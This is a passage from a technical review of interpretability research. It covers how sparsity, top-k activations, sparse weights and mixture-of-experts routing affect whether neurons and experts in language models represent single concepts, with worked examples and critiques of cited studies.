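An L1 penalty on activations can align every feature with an axis and still leave polysemantic neurons. *Incidental polysemanticity* (Lecomte et al., 2023) shows this with an autoencoder that has enough hidden neurons to give every feature its own. Each input contains a single feature, and the encoder and decoder share the same weights. The penalty applies to the hidden layer, which is linear, and ReLU acts only on the output.

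Let w be the hidden vector for one feature. Apart from constant factors, the reconstruction loss pushes each entry wₖ away from zero with strength (1 − ‖w‖²)|wₖ|, while the penalty pulls it towards zero with strength λ. An entry therefore grows only if its absolute value is above

λ / (1 − ‖w‖²).

With λ = 0.01 and ‖w‖² = 0.9, this threshold is 0.1, so an entry of 0.2 grows and an entry of 0.05 shrinks. As ‖w‖² approaches 1, the threshold rises and progressively larger entries shrink to zero, until only one neuron represents the feature.

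Lecomte and colleagues included the penalty partly to break the hidden layer's rotational symmetry. In a later comment, Lecomte says the penalty was strong enough to align the features completely with the axes.

The winner is usually the neuron that happened to respond most strongly to the feature at the start of training. With n features and m neurons, any two features have the same strongest neuron with probability 1/m, so about n²/2m pairs collide. In half of these pairs, the two features have the same sign on the neuron, so they interfere with each other and at least one has to move to another neuron. In the other half, the signs are opposite. For example, the neuron might settle at 1 for dogs and −1 for aeroplanes, and the output ReLU would remove the wrong reading in each case. This arrangement does not increase the loss, so training does not push the features apart.

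That leaves about n²/4m polysemantic neurons, which matched the experimental results. For 100 features, this is about 25 in a layer of 100 neurons and 2.5 in a layer of 1,000. The number of neurons has to grow roughly as the square of the number of features before collisions become unlikely.

A commenter objected that the result probably depends on features never occurring together. If a dog and an aeroplane appeared in the same input, their activations of 1 and −1 would cancel, which would push training to separate them. Lecomte and colleagues replied that most unrelated features seldom occur together, but they had not measured how the number of polysemantic neurons changes when some do. A ReLU on the hidden layer would also rule out this arrangement, since it removes negative activations. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), a later version of the work, finds that noise in the neurons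 can have a similar effect to the penalty.

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) provides further evidence that initialization matters. A strong L1 penalty hurt performance, and a weak one left more polysemantic neurons. Initializing the biases to negative values, without any penalty, made neurons about as monosemantic as the best L1 penalty did, with a lower loss.

### Language models with sparse neurons

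One can also build sparsity into the model instead of training a dictionary afterwards. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) did this for the MLP layers of a small transformer trained on simple children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, and top-k keeps only the eight largest activations for each token.

To measure interpretability, they sampled 100 neurons from each model. A language model described the text that activated each neuron most, then used the description to try to separate ten new examples that activated the neuron from ten that did not. Guessing would score 0.5.

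| Model | Neurons per layer | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with the same loss | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Ordinary, with the same width | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Top-k, eight active | 8,192 | 0.866 |

Most of the improvement came from top-k, not the extra width. For 14 of 15 further prompts, a group of at most 50 neurons was enough to give the model's chosen next word at least 95% of its original probability. The median group size was 12.

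The scores may overstate how specific the neurons are, because random text is easy to recognise as unrelated to a description. For example, Gao and colleagues describe a feature that responded to the ends of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every use of "stop" still scored well in an earlier automated test. This weakness also affects the scores of ordinary neurons, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

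The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer to match the ordinary model's loss, though it used few of them at a time. Across 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues found that lowering k from 64 to 8 raised the loss by about as much as a 2.3-fold increase in width lowered it. Dead neurons limit how much widening the layers can help. They made up 3.5% of the main model's neurons but 22.9% when the layers were twice as wide.

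Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, applied top-k to the hidden states passed between layers, in all but the last two layers. This gives a transformer's residual stream a privileged basis that it would otherwise lack. For example, one coordinate represented the concept of work across layers, and increasing its activation made the model write about work.

They used entropy to measure how widely each coordinate's activity was spread over the vocabulary. Entropy was about 6 to 7 in the sparse layers and mostly 8 to 9.5 in ordinary models. Lower entropy means a coordinate responds to fewer tokens, but those tokens need not be related. A coordinate that responded equally to "work" and "banana" would have an entropy of 0.69, while one that responded equally to ten synonyms of "work" would have 2.3.

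Takahashi and colleagues' results suggest that top-k materially harms performance, although they say it does not. In their largest models, top-k raised perplexity from 9.33 to 11.63 and lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 64.1% to 32.6%. Most of these questions have four answer choices, so guessing gives about 25%. An ordinary model with half the hidden width had a similar perplexity of 11.76 but answered 56.3% correctly.

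Sparsity inside MLP layers seems to reduce performance much less. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, found that a mild L1 penalty could make more than 99% of MLP activations zero with almost no loss of performance on downstream tasks. They wanted faster models and did not examine what the neurons represent. The number of active neurons varied widely between tokens, and the maximum was often orders of magnitude above the average. A fixed k prevents this variation, which may be one reason top-k reduces performance more.

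Ordinary neurons may also be more useful than the low scores in the table suggest. Arora and colleagues found that the MLP neurons of an existing language model describe its computations about as sparsely as the entries of a sparse autoencoder do, if the neurons are chosen with a good method. Models without added sparsity are therefore a strong baseline, at least for finding a small circuit for one task.

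### Sparse weights

Sparse weights also single out axes. Rotating the hidden vectors by 45 degrees means changing a weight row of (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71) to preserve the output, so the hidden vectors of a network limited to a few nonzero weights can't be rotated freely. Rescaling a coordinate keeps every zero in place, so normalisation gains can still be folded into the weights.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models on Python code with as few as one in 1,000 weights nonzero. In most places in the network, they also kept only the largest quarter of the activations. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could do the task with everything else fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

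One circuit determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. A neuron detects the opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. Only some of its nodes were monosemantic on all the training data. In harder tasks, the model often represented a concept with several nodes that also had other functions.

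Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones of similar ability, and many of their neurons are dead. Adding some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between performance and circuit size, but adding too much worsened it. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can interpret a substantial share of the nonzero weights individually, far more than in ordinary models.

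### Recovering known neurons with a separate dictionary

If a sparse autoencoder fails to find a concept, the model may not represent it, or the autoencoder may have missed it. A model with built-in sparsity lets researchers check which, because they know which neurons are active. In Korznikov and colleagues' model, each neuron adds a fixed vector to the layer's output, scaled by its activation. They trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer's output, with the correct dictionary size (8,192) and k (8), and compared its decoder directions with the neurons' vectors.

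The autoencoder left 3.8% of the variance unexplained, but the average cosine similarity between a neuron's vector and the closest decoder direction was only 0.465. Random directions would give about 0.24, because the output has only 256 dimensions and there are thousands of directions. A transcoder, which predicts the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. As in Young's experiments, a dictionary could reconstruct accurately without finding the model's units, and here this happened even when the dictionary had the right size and sparsity.

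### Split, absorbed and merged concepts

Sparsity can also favour the wrong units. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" as two perpendicular features, and both are present at strength 1 in any text about dogs. A dictionary that keeps them separate needs two active entries, with an L1 norm of 2. If the "dog" entry instead points halfway between the two features, it alone can represent both at strength 1.41. The "animal" entry then responds to every animal except dogs. Researchers call this absorption, and both top-k and an L1 penalty reward it. Bereska and colleagues note that using the same weights for encoding and decoding can help prevent it.

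A wide dictionary may also split one concept into several narrower ones, and an entry may merge features that often occur together. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* argues that both follow from the need to reconstruct the data accurately with few active entries, so both can happen in narrow dictionaries too, although earlier work associated splitting with wide ones. Adding entries is therefore not a complete remedy.

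Dictionaries also vary between training runs. On the artificial data that Wang and colleagues used, the best matching between two ordinary top-k autoencoders had an average cosine similarity of only 0.57. The uniqueness condition doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to perfect reconstructions. Real autoencoders always leave some error, and many different dictionaries can reconstruct the data almost perfectly.

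Building the sparsity into the model removes one source of this variation, since the model's neurons are the units it computes with. But two models trained from different random weights could still divide the same concepts differently. The 35 models of Korznikov and colleagues all started from the same random seed and saw the data in the same order, so they can't be used to measure how much the neurons would change with different starting weights.

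## Expert routing and what experts specialise in

Top-k selection can switch off single neurons. A mixture-of-experts layer applies it to whole blocks of neurons, called experts, so each token passes through only a few of them. Experts might be natural units to interpret if each handled its own subject, such as medicine or Spanish, but recent studies disagree about whether they do.

### Scoring, selecting and balancing experts

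A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single MLP in a transformer layer with M smaller ones and a router that chooses among them. For a token's vector x, the router computes one score per expert and turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

s = Rx

gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_M))

The layer then runs only the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their weighted outputs gᵢEᵢ(x). Suppose R has rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and the token's vector is (3, 1). The scores are 3, 1 and −4, and the weights are about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.001. With k = 1, only the first expert runs, and the layer outputs 0.88E₁(x). Some models rescale the selected weights so that they add up to 1.

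The language model OLMoE has 64 experts in each layer and uses 8 of them for each token. gpt-oss-20b has 32 per layer and uses 4, and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 and uses 8. Such models can store far more weights than they use on any one token.

An expert that the router never selects learns nothing, so training can settle on a few experts and waste the rest. Developers usually prevent this with a load-balancing loss. A common version is

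αM(f₁P₁ + … + f_MP_M),

where fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the expert's average weight before selection, and α is a small constant. With two experts and k = 1, perfectly even use costs 2α(0.25 + 0.25) = α, while sending every token to one expert with full confidence costs 2α.

### Which changes of basis routing allows

Routing gives no coordinate of the layer's input a special status. If we rotate the input x by a matrix Q and replace the router's matrix R by RQ⁻¹, the scores stay the same, because (RQ⁻¹)(Qx) = Rx. Each expert also starts by multiplying x by a matrix, which we can adjust in the same way. In the example, a 45-degree rotation turns the input (3, 1) into (1.41, 2.83) and the router's first row (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71), and the score is still 3.

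Routing does give the list of experts a privileged basis. We can reorder the experts if we reorder the rows of the router matrix R to match, but we can't mix them, because averaging two experts' scores would change which expert runs. We can also add the same vector to every row of R, since this shifts all the scores by the same amount and affects neither the ranking nor the weights. Only the differences between rows matter, so a single row doesn't show what its expert responds to.

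Routing does not create a privileged basis inside an expert, because the weight gᵢ multiplies the expert's whole output by one number, much as an mLSTM's forget gate multiplies its whole memory. If the experts were linear, the neurons within each expert could be mixed freely without changing its output, while the experts themselves stayed distinct. The neurons in real experts have a privileged basis only because each expert applies an activation function such as SwiGLU to them.

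Trained routers still rely on some stored coordinates more than others. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) found a correlation of about 0.6 across six models between the average size of each input coordinate and the average size of the router's weights on it. A classifier using only the largest 2% of coordinates predicted the top expert about 30 to 80% of the time, while one using a random 2% rarely did better than chance. The architecture doesn't require this pattern, since rotating the model would remove it without changing any routing decision. The large coordinates may be outliers of the kind that Adam produces, but the study did not test this.

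### Less superposition in toy models

Chaudhari and colleagues tested whether dividing a network into experts reduces superposition. They extended the small autoencoders from *Toy Models of Superposition* with a router that chose which expert compressed and reconstructed each input. The inputs contained 100 independent features. The dense model, which had no separate experts, had 20 hidden coordinates, and the others split the same 20 among 4, 10 or 20 experts.

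The dense model stored the most features per dimension, and this number fell toward one as the number of experts rose. Chaudhari and colleagues explain this by interference. In a dense model, any two features can interfere, but features that go to different experts cannot.

The dense model reconstructed its inputs more accurately than the mixture-of-experts models at every level of sparsity, because its greater superposition let it store more features. The gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

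The trend may also depend partly on the measure, which divides by k, the number of experts used per input (1, 2 and 5 in the three divided models). Dividing by k is correct if the measure weights each expert by how often the router selects it, since these frequencies add up to k. But the paper also describes the weights as average gate values, which add up to 1. Dividing those by k would lower the scores of models with a larger k even if their features overlapped just as much.

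Chaudhari and colleagues were not studying basis alignment, and their design does almost nothing to align features with individual neurons. An expert computes h = Wx and reconstructs the input as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), with no activation function on h. Rotating h by an orthogonal matrix Q changes W to QW, but the output stays the same because (QW)ᵀ(QW) = WᵀW. In an expert with five hidden coordinates, any rotation of those coordinates therefore works equally well. The experiment is evidence that features overlap less, but not that any single neuron has a meaning.

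Experiments by Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that routing influences what an expert learns. They trained 100 models with ten experts each and counted the features that each expert represented with little interference. With ordinary random starting weights, 461 of the 1,000 experts had no such feature. For the 387 experts with exactly one, the router chose the expert 67% of the time when its feature was the only one present, compared with about 10% of the time overall. When the router started with particular features assigned to each expert, the 67% rose to 100%, and the number of experts with no such feature fell to 335.

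### Neurons inside real experts

Herbst and colleagues looked for a similar effect in 12 language models. They applied the sparse probes of Gurnee and colleagues to 58 concepts from grammar, LaTeX, program code and ordinary text. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept. They trained probes on 1 to 64 neurons in every layer of the dense models and in every expert of the mixture-of-experts models, then reported the best result for each concept.

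A single expert neuron often predicted a concept almost perfectly, while dense models usually needed several neurons. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, did better than a dense model from the same family with about seven times as many active parameters. Single neurons also predicted concepts better in models that used a smaller share of their experts. They did much better in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 1 expert in 16, than in Mixtral, which uses 1 in 4.

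Part of this advantage comes from probing each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. If an expert receives 20% of all French tokens and one of its neurons identifies them perfectly, that neuron has an F1 score of 1 on the expert's tokens. Its F1 score on all tokens is only 0.33, because it misses the other 80% of French tokens. Filtering can also inflate scores by making the classes unbalanced. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are French, a probe that labels every token French has an F1 score of 0.95.

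Filtering out tokens routed to other experts is reasonable because an expert's neurons aren't computed for those tokens. The result fairly describes the router and the neuron together, but it is weaker evidence that the neuron would be monosemantic by itself.

Choosing the best expert and layer also favours sparse models. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers of 128 experts, so there are 6,144 candidates for each concept, whereas a dense model has one per layer. Each expert receives only about 310 of the 5,000 tokens on average, and a quarter of those, about 80, form its test set. If the best expert is chosen by these same test scores, the highest of thousands of scores on such small sets will be high partly by luck. Models with more experts and sparser routing benefit most, so this could account for some of the trend with sparsity. A fair control would select from equally many groups of neurons in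 the dense model, and would also rotate the neurons inside each expert.

### Describing whole experts

Herbst and colleagues then tried to describe each expert in one sentence. A selected expert's output may be close to zero, so they ranked passages by the size of the expert's largest contribution to the residual stream, gᵢ‖Eᵢ(x)‖. A language model wrote the description from the top 20 passages and the words that the expert's output made more likely. A second model used the description to separate ten passages where the expert was active from ten where other experts were. Its F1 score was above 0.8 for most descriptions.

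The descriptions mostly name narrow tasks rather than broad subjects. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, and another completes chemical names such as "glutamine". An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the administrative geography of Iran.

To check that the experts perform these tasks, Herbst and colleagues wrote new prompts for 30 OLMoE experts. For example, an expert that completes idioms should raise the score of "room" after "the elephant in the". In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. OLMoE uses eight experts at a time, so a place in the top eight means only that the router selected the expert and that the expert raised the word's score. But a randomly chosen expert would be selected only 12.5% of the time, so the result still supports the descriptions. The control prompts add little evidence, because the router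 did not select the expert on 80% of them, and it would not select an average expert on 87.5% of tokens.

Herbst and colleagues also grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and compared the words each expert promotes with the average for its layer. In late layers, the experts differed most from the average when the clusters were smallest, which the researchers take as evidence that experts perform narrow tasks. However, they measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which never increases when categories are merged, so smaller clusters would tend to give higher scores even for experts with broad subjects.

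### Several unrelated topics in one expert

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, reach a different conclusion about whole experts. They propose that an expert specialises in a collection of narrow, largely unrelated topics. Their alternative hypothesis is that an expert's topics form one coherent domain, so that a medical expert, for example, would cover anatomy, diseases and medical procedures.

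They used sparse autoencoders to split the model's activations into features and estimated how much removing each feature would change the router's choice of an expert. They then took the 20 most predictive features for each expert, had a language model describe them, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. One coherent domain should put all 20 features into a single cluster. If the features were assigned to equal-sized clusters at random, they would occupy

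50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

clusters on average. The real averages were 11.3 for a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for the last layer of OLMoE. An expert's features are thus more closely related than random ones, but they are far from a single topic.

Neither benchmark is exact. A medical expert could easily occupy three or four of the 50 clusters, so one cluster is a very strict standard for a domain. Real clusters also differ in size, which lowers the number expected by chance and makes the experts look less coherent than the comparison with 16.6 suggests. The method also assigns each feature to at most one expert. If two experts share medical text, its features are split between them, and less related features may fill the remaining places. These choices could shift the result by a few clusters, but turning 11 clusters into one domain would take a much larger shift.

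RouterInterp, their method for explaining an expert, starts from 45 such features. For each feature, a language model looks at passages where the feature is present and compares those where the router selects the expert with those where it does not. The language model then combines the patterns it finds into one description. Some descriptions combine subjects as different as C preprocessor directives and herbs and spices.

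Lasy and colleagues scored each description on 15 passages that used the expert and 85 that did not. They compared their method with that of Herbst and colleagues and with a list of the 100 tokens that most often go to the expert.

| Basis of the explanation | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Passages with the largest effect on the output | 0.38 | 0.31 |
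| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Always predicting that the expert is active would score 0.26. RouterInterp clearly improves on the other methods, but its explanations are incomplete. On gpt-oss-20b, a version with sparser features found 64% of the passages that used the expert, but 53% of the passages it picked out did not use it.

### Where the findings conflict

The results about neurons are compatible with the results about routing. An expert in OLMoE has 1,024 neurons, so it could have one monosemantic neuron for C directives and another for herbs without being monosemantic as a whole. Lasy and colleagues use the same idea of interference as Chaudhari and colleagues to explain why a router might group topics this way. Unrelated topics seldom occur together, so grouping herbs with C directives can cause less interference than grouping them with recipes.

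The two studies disagree about whole experts, for which the same method scored above 0.8 in one and below 0.4 in the other. Much of this gap comes from how the studies tested the descriptions. Suppose a scorer using an expert's description accepts 80% of the passages that used the expert and 20% of those that didn't. With ten passages of each kind, the description's F1 is 0.80. With 15 passages that used the expert and 85 that didn't, the scorer accepts 12 correct passages and 17 wrong ones, and F1 falls to 0.55. Lasy and colleagues also used a stricter scorer and drew their passages from everything the expert processes, whereas Herbst and colleagues drew theirs from where the expert had its strongest effects.

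That choice of passages matters because load balancing makes every expert process many tokens, an average of 12.5% of all tokens in OLMoE. If one token in 1,000 closes a LaTeX bracket, those tokens can be at most 0.8% of what an average expert processes. A description that mentions only closing LaTeX brackets may be right about where the expert has its largest effect and still leave out more than 99% of the tokens it processes. Consistent with this, Lasy and colleagues found that for 19% of OLMoE experts, the descriptions based on the largest effects were too narrow and scored exactly zero.

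So an expert does more than one thing, but it could still be a specialist in the sense that most of its influence on the output comes from one task. To test this, one could add up the size of an expert's contributions over ordinary text and calculate what share falls on tokens that fit its description. Neither study reports this share.

### How load balancing discourages domains

Load balancing may also affect which topics share an expert. If a training batch contains only mathematics, the load-balancing loss pushes the router to spread mathematical tokens over all the experts, so no expert can specialise in mathematics as a whole.

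Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) work this out for a simplified loss in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. They write each token's vector as a shared part plus a part that differs between tokens. Suppose the first coordinate stands for mathematics and a batch contains the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1). A router with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) sends both to the first expert. With the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), the scores are 11 and 9 for the first token and 9 and 11 for the second, so each expert gets one token. The two rows now have the same first entry, so the mathematics coordinate no longer affects the choice.

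In a large and varied batch, the shared part contains only what nearly all text has in common, and ignoring it does little harm, but in a small batch the shared part can be the topic itself. Wang and colleagues suggest that this explains why, in an earlier experiment, models balanced over small batches used their experts in the same way for every topic.

Some evidence for this comes from trained models. In gpt-oss-20b, the vectors of different tokens become more alike in deeper layers, but the router's scores do not, because the router puts little weight on the direction the vectors share. Trinity-Mini, which balances its experts without a load-balancing loss, showed no sign of this. But it was also trained with Muon instead of a variant of Adam, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

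It is unclear how much small batches explain the mixed topics in OLMoE. The model was trained on batches of 4 million tokens, which must cover many subjects, so batch size can explain the mixing only if the loss was calculated over smaller parts of each batch.

Even without a balancing loss, a router can separate tokens only to the extent that their hidden vectors differ. Its scores are a linear function of the hidden vector x, so tokens with similar vectors get similar scores. Wang and colleagues confirmed this in five models. They also found that tokens with very different vectors sometimes get similar scores, so unrelated topics can share an expert.

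### Paths through several experts

A combination of experts can be more specific than any single expert. Ye and colleagues grouped tokens by the top expert in each of nine successive layers of gpt-oss-20b. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning, and another contained words for cholesterol, sugar and fat in three languages.

With 32 experts in each layer, there are about 35 trillion possible paths, and the study used about 10 million tokens. Dividing tokens this finely would probably produce coherent groups whatever the division was based on. A comparison by Ye and colleagues in the same study supports this. They separated each hidden vector into the part that affects the router's scores and the part that doesn't, clustered each part in every layer, and grouped tokens by their clusters. At least 95% of the groups were interpretable whichever part was used.

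Ten tokens from a group based on the part that affects routing included 4.3 different tokens on average, compared with 1.1 for groups based on the other part. Routing therefore seems to follow meaning more than spelling. The result also fits Lasy and colleagues' finding, because an expert can handle many topics at one layer while routing choices at other layers distinguish between those topics.

### Monet's 262,144 experts

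If experts mix topics because there are too few of them, adding more should help. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, built language models with 262,144 experts in every layer. Storing so many separate networks would take too much memory, so they assembled each expert from two parts. One version has 512 input matrices Uᵢ and 512 output matrices Vⱼ, and any pair makes an expert:

Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼσ(Uᵢx), leaving out the biases

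The router scores the two parts separately and multiplies their weights. Training includes a balancing loss and a penalty for spreading the router's weight over several parts instead of concentrating it on one.

Monet also has less rotational freedom than an ordinary router. In Park and colleagues' equations, the router scores one set of expert parts using the first half of the input's coordinates and the other set using the second half. Its weights can compensate for a rotation within either half, but not for one that mixes the halves. This privileges the division into halves, but no single coordinate.

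Some experts have clear subjects, such as U.S. states or chemical compounds. One responds to "Bay" in the names of places and another to the same letters in "Bayesian". Park and colleagues tested how separate the experts are by removing some from a model trained on code. When they removed the Python experts, the share of Python problems the model could solve within 100 attempts fell by 30.6 percentage points, while the average for five other languages fell by 1.1. The separation was less clear for JavaScript, where removing the JavaScript experts lowered the share by only 9.1 points.

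In one study, an expert counted as specialised in one of 14 academic subjects if the router was at least twice as likely to choose it for that subject as for any other. No expert in OLMoE met this standard, which is consistent with the conclusion of both Herbst and colleagues and Lasy and colleagues that ordinary experts don't cover broad domains.

The better version of Monet scored slightly below dense models of similar size. At about 4 billion parameters, it averaged 51.1% on eight benchmarks, compared with 52.0% for the dense model, and the gap grew to 1.7 points when the prompts included worked examples. Monet also computes all the parts of its experts for every token, so it loses much of the reduction in computation that usually motivates using experts. Its experts are not independent either, because each shares its input matrix with 511 others.

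### MoE-X and sparse experts

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* that a mixture-of-experts layer is equivalent to one very wide MLP. The wide MLP's hidden vector joins the hidden vectors of all the experts, each multiplied by its router weight, so the unselected experts contribute blocks of zeros. The layer is therefore sparse across experts by design, but the neurons within a selected expert are usually all active.

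The MoE-X design uses ReLU in the experts, so that many neurons are exactly zero, and its router selects the experts with the fewest estimated active neurons. To avoid running every expert, the router estimates this number from the mean and variance of the expert's input weights for each coordinate.

This router does privilege the coordinates of its input. Part of the estimate is a weighted sum of squares, σ₁²x₁² + σ₂²x₂² + …, with one variance for each coordinate. Rotating the first two coordinates by 45 degrees turns x₁² into ½(x₁′ + x₂′)², which contains the product x₁′x₂′. A weighted sum of squares can't produce that product, so no new choice of variances can compensate for the rotation unless σ₁² and σ₂² are equal.

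Yang and colleagues trained small models on records of chess games, where the board position provides a list of properties that neurons might represent. They measured how well the best single neuron predicted each property and how well the neurons together could reconstruct the board.

| Model | Single neurons | Whole board |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Monet, better version | 0.312 | 0.528 |
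| Ordinary experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| Ordinary router, ReLU experts | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Most of the gain over ordinary experts comes from ReLU, which reduced the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166. The new router adds little. All the models used the same number of parameters per token, but those with eight experts had four times as many neurons in total as the dense model. The single-neuron measure therefore had more candidates in those models, and widening a dense model also raised its score.

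Monet did worse than the dense model on this test. Yang and colleagues suspect that experts assembled from shared parts can't work independently. But the test measures hidden neurons, while Park and colleagues base their claims on which experts the router chooses, so Monet could do poorly by one measure and well by the other.

The smaller of two MoE-X models had a perplexity of 19.4 on ordinary text, compared with 18.4 for an ordinary mixture-of-experts model and 22.8 for a dense model with fewer active parameters. The larger MoE-X model did slightly better than the ordinary mixture-of-experts model on two of four datasets and slightly worse on the other two. Automatic descriptions of MoE-X neurons were about as accurate as those of sparse autoencoder features at the smaller size, and more accurate at the larger one.

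Shrinking an expert to a single neuron doesn't guarantee a clear subject either. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes such experts as monosemantic by construction, because each can write to the residual stream along only one direction. Yet when it translated those directions into words, only 15% of the experts specialised in a recognisable category, such as time, geography or finance.
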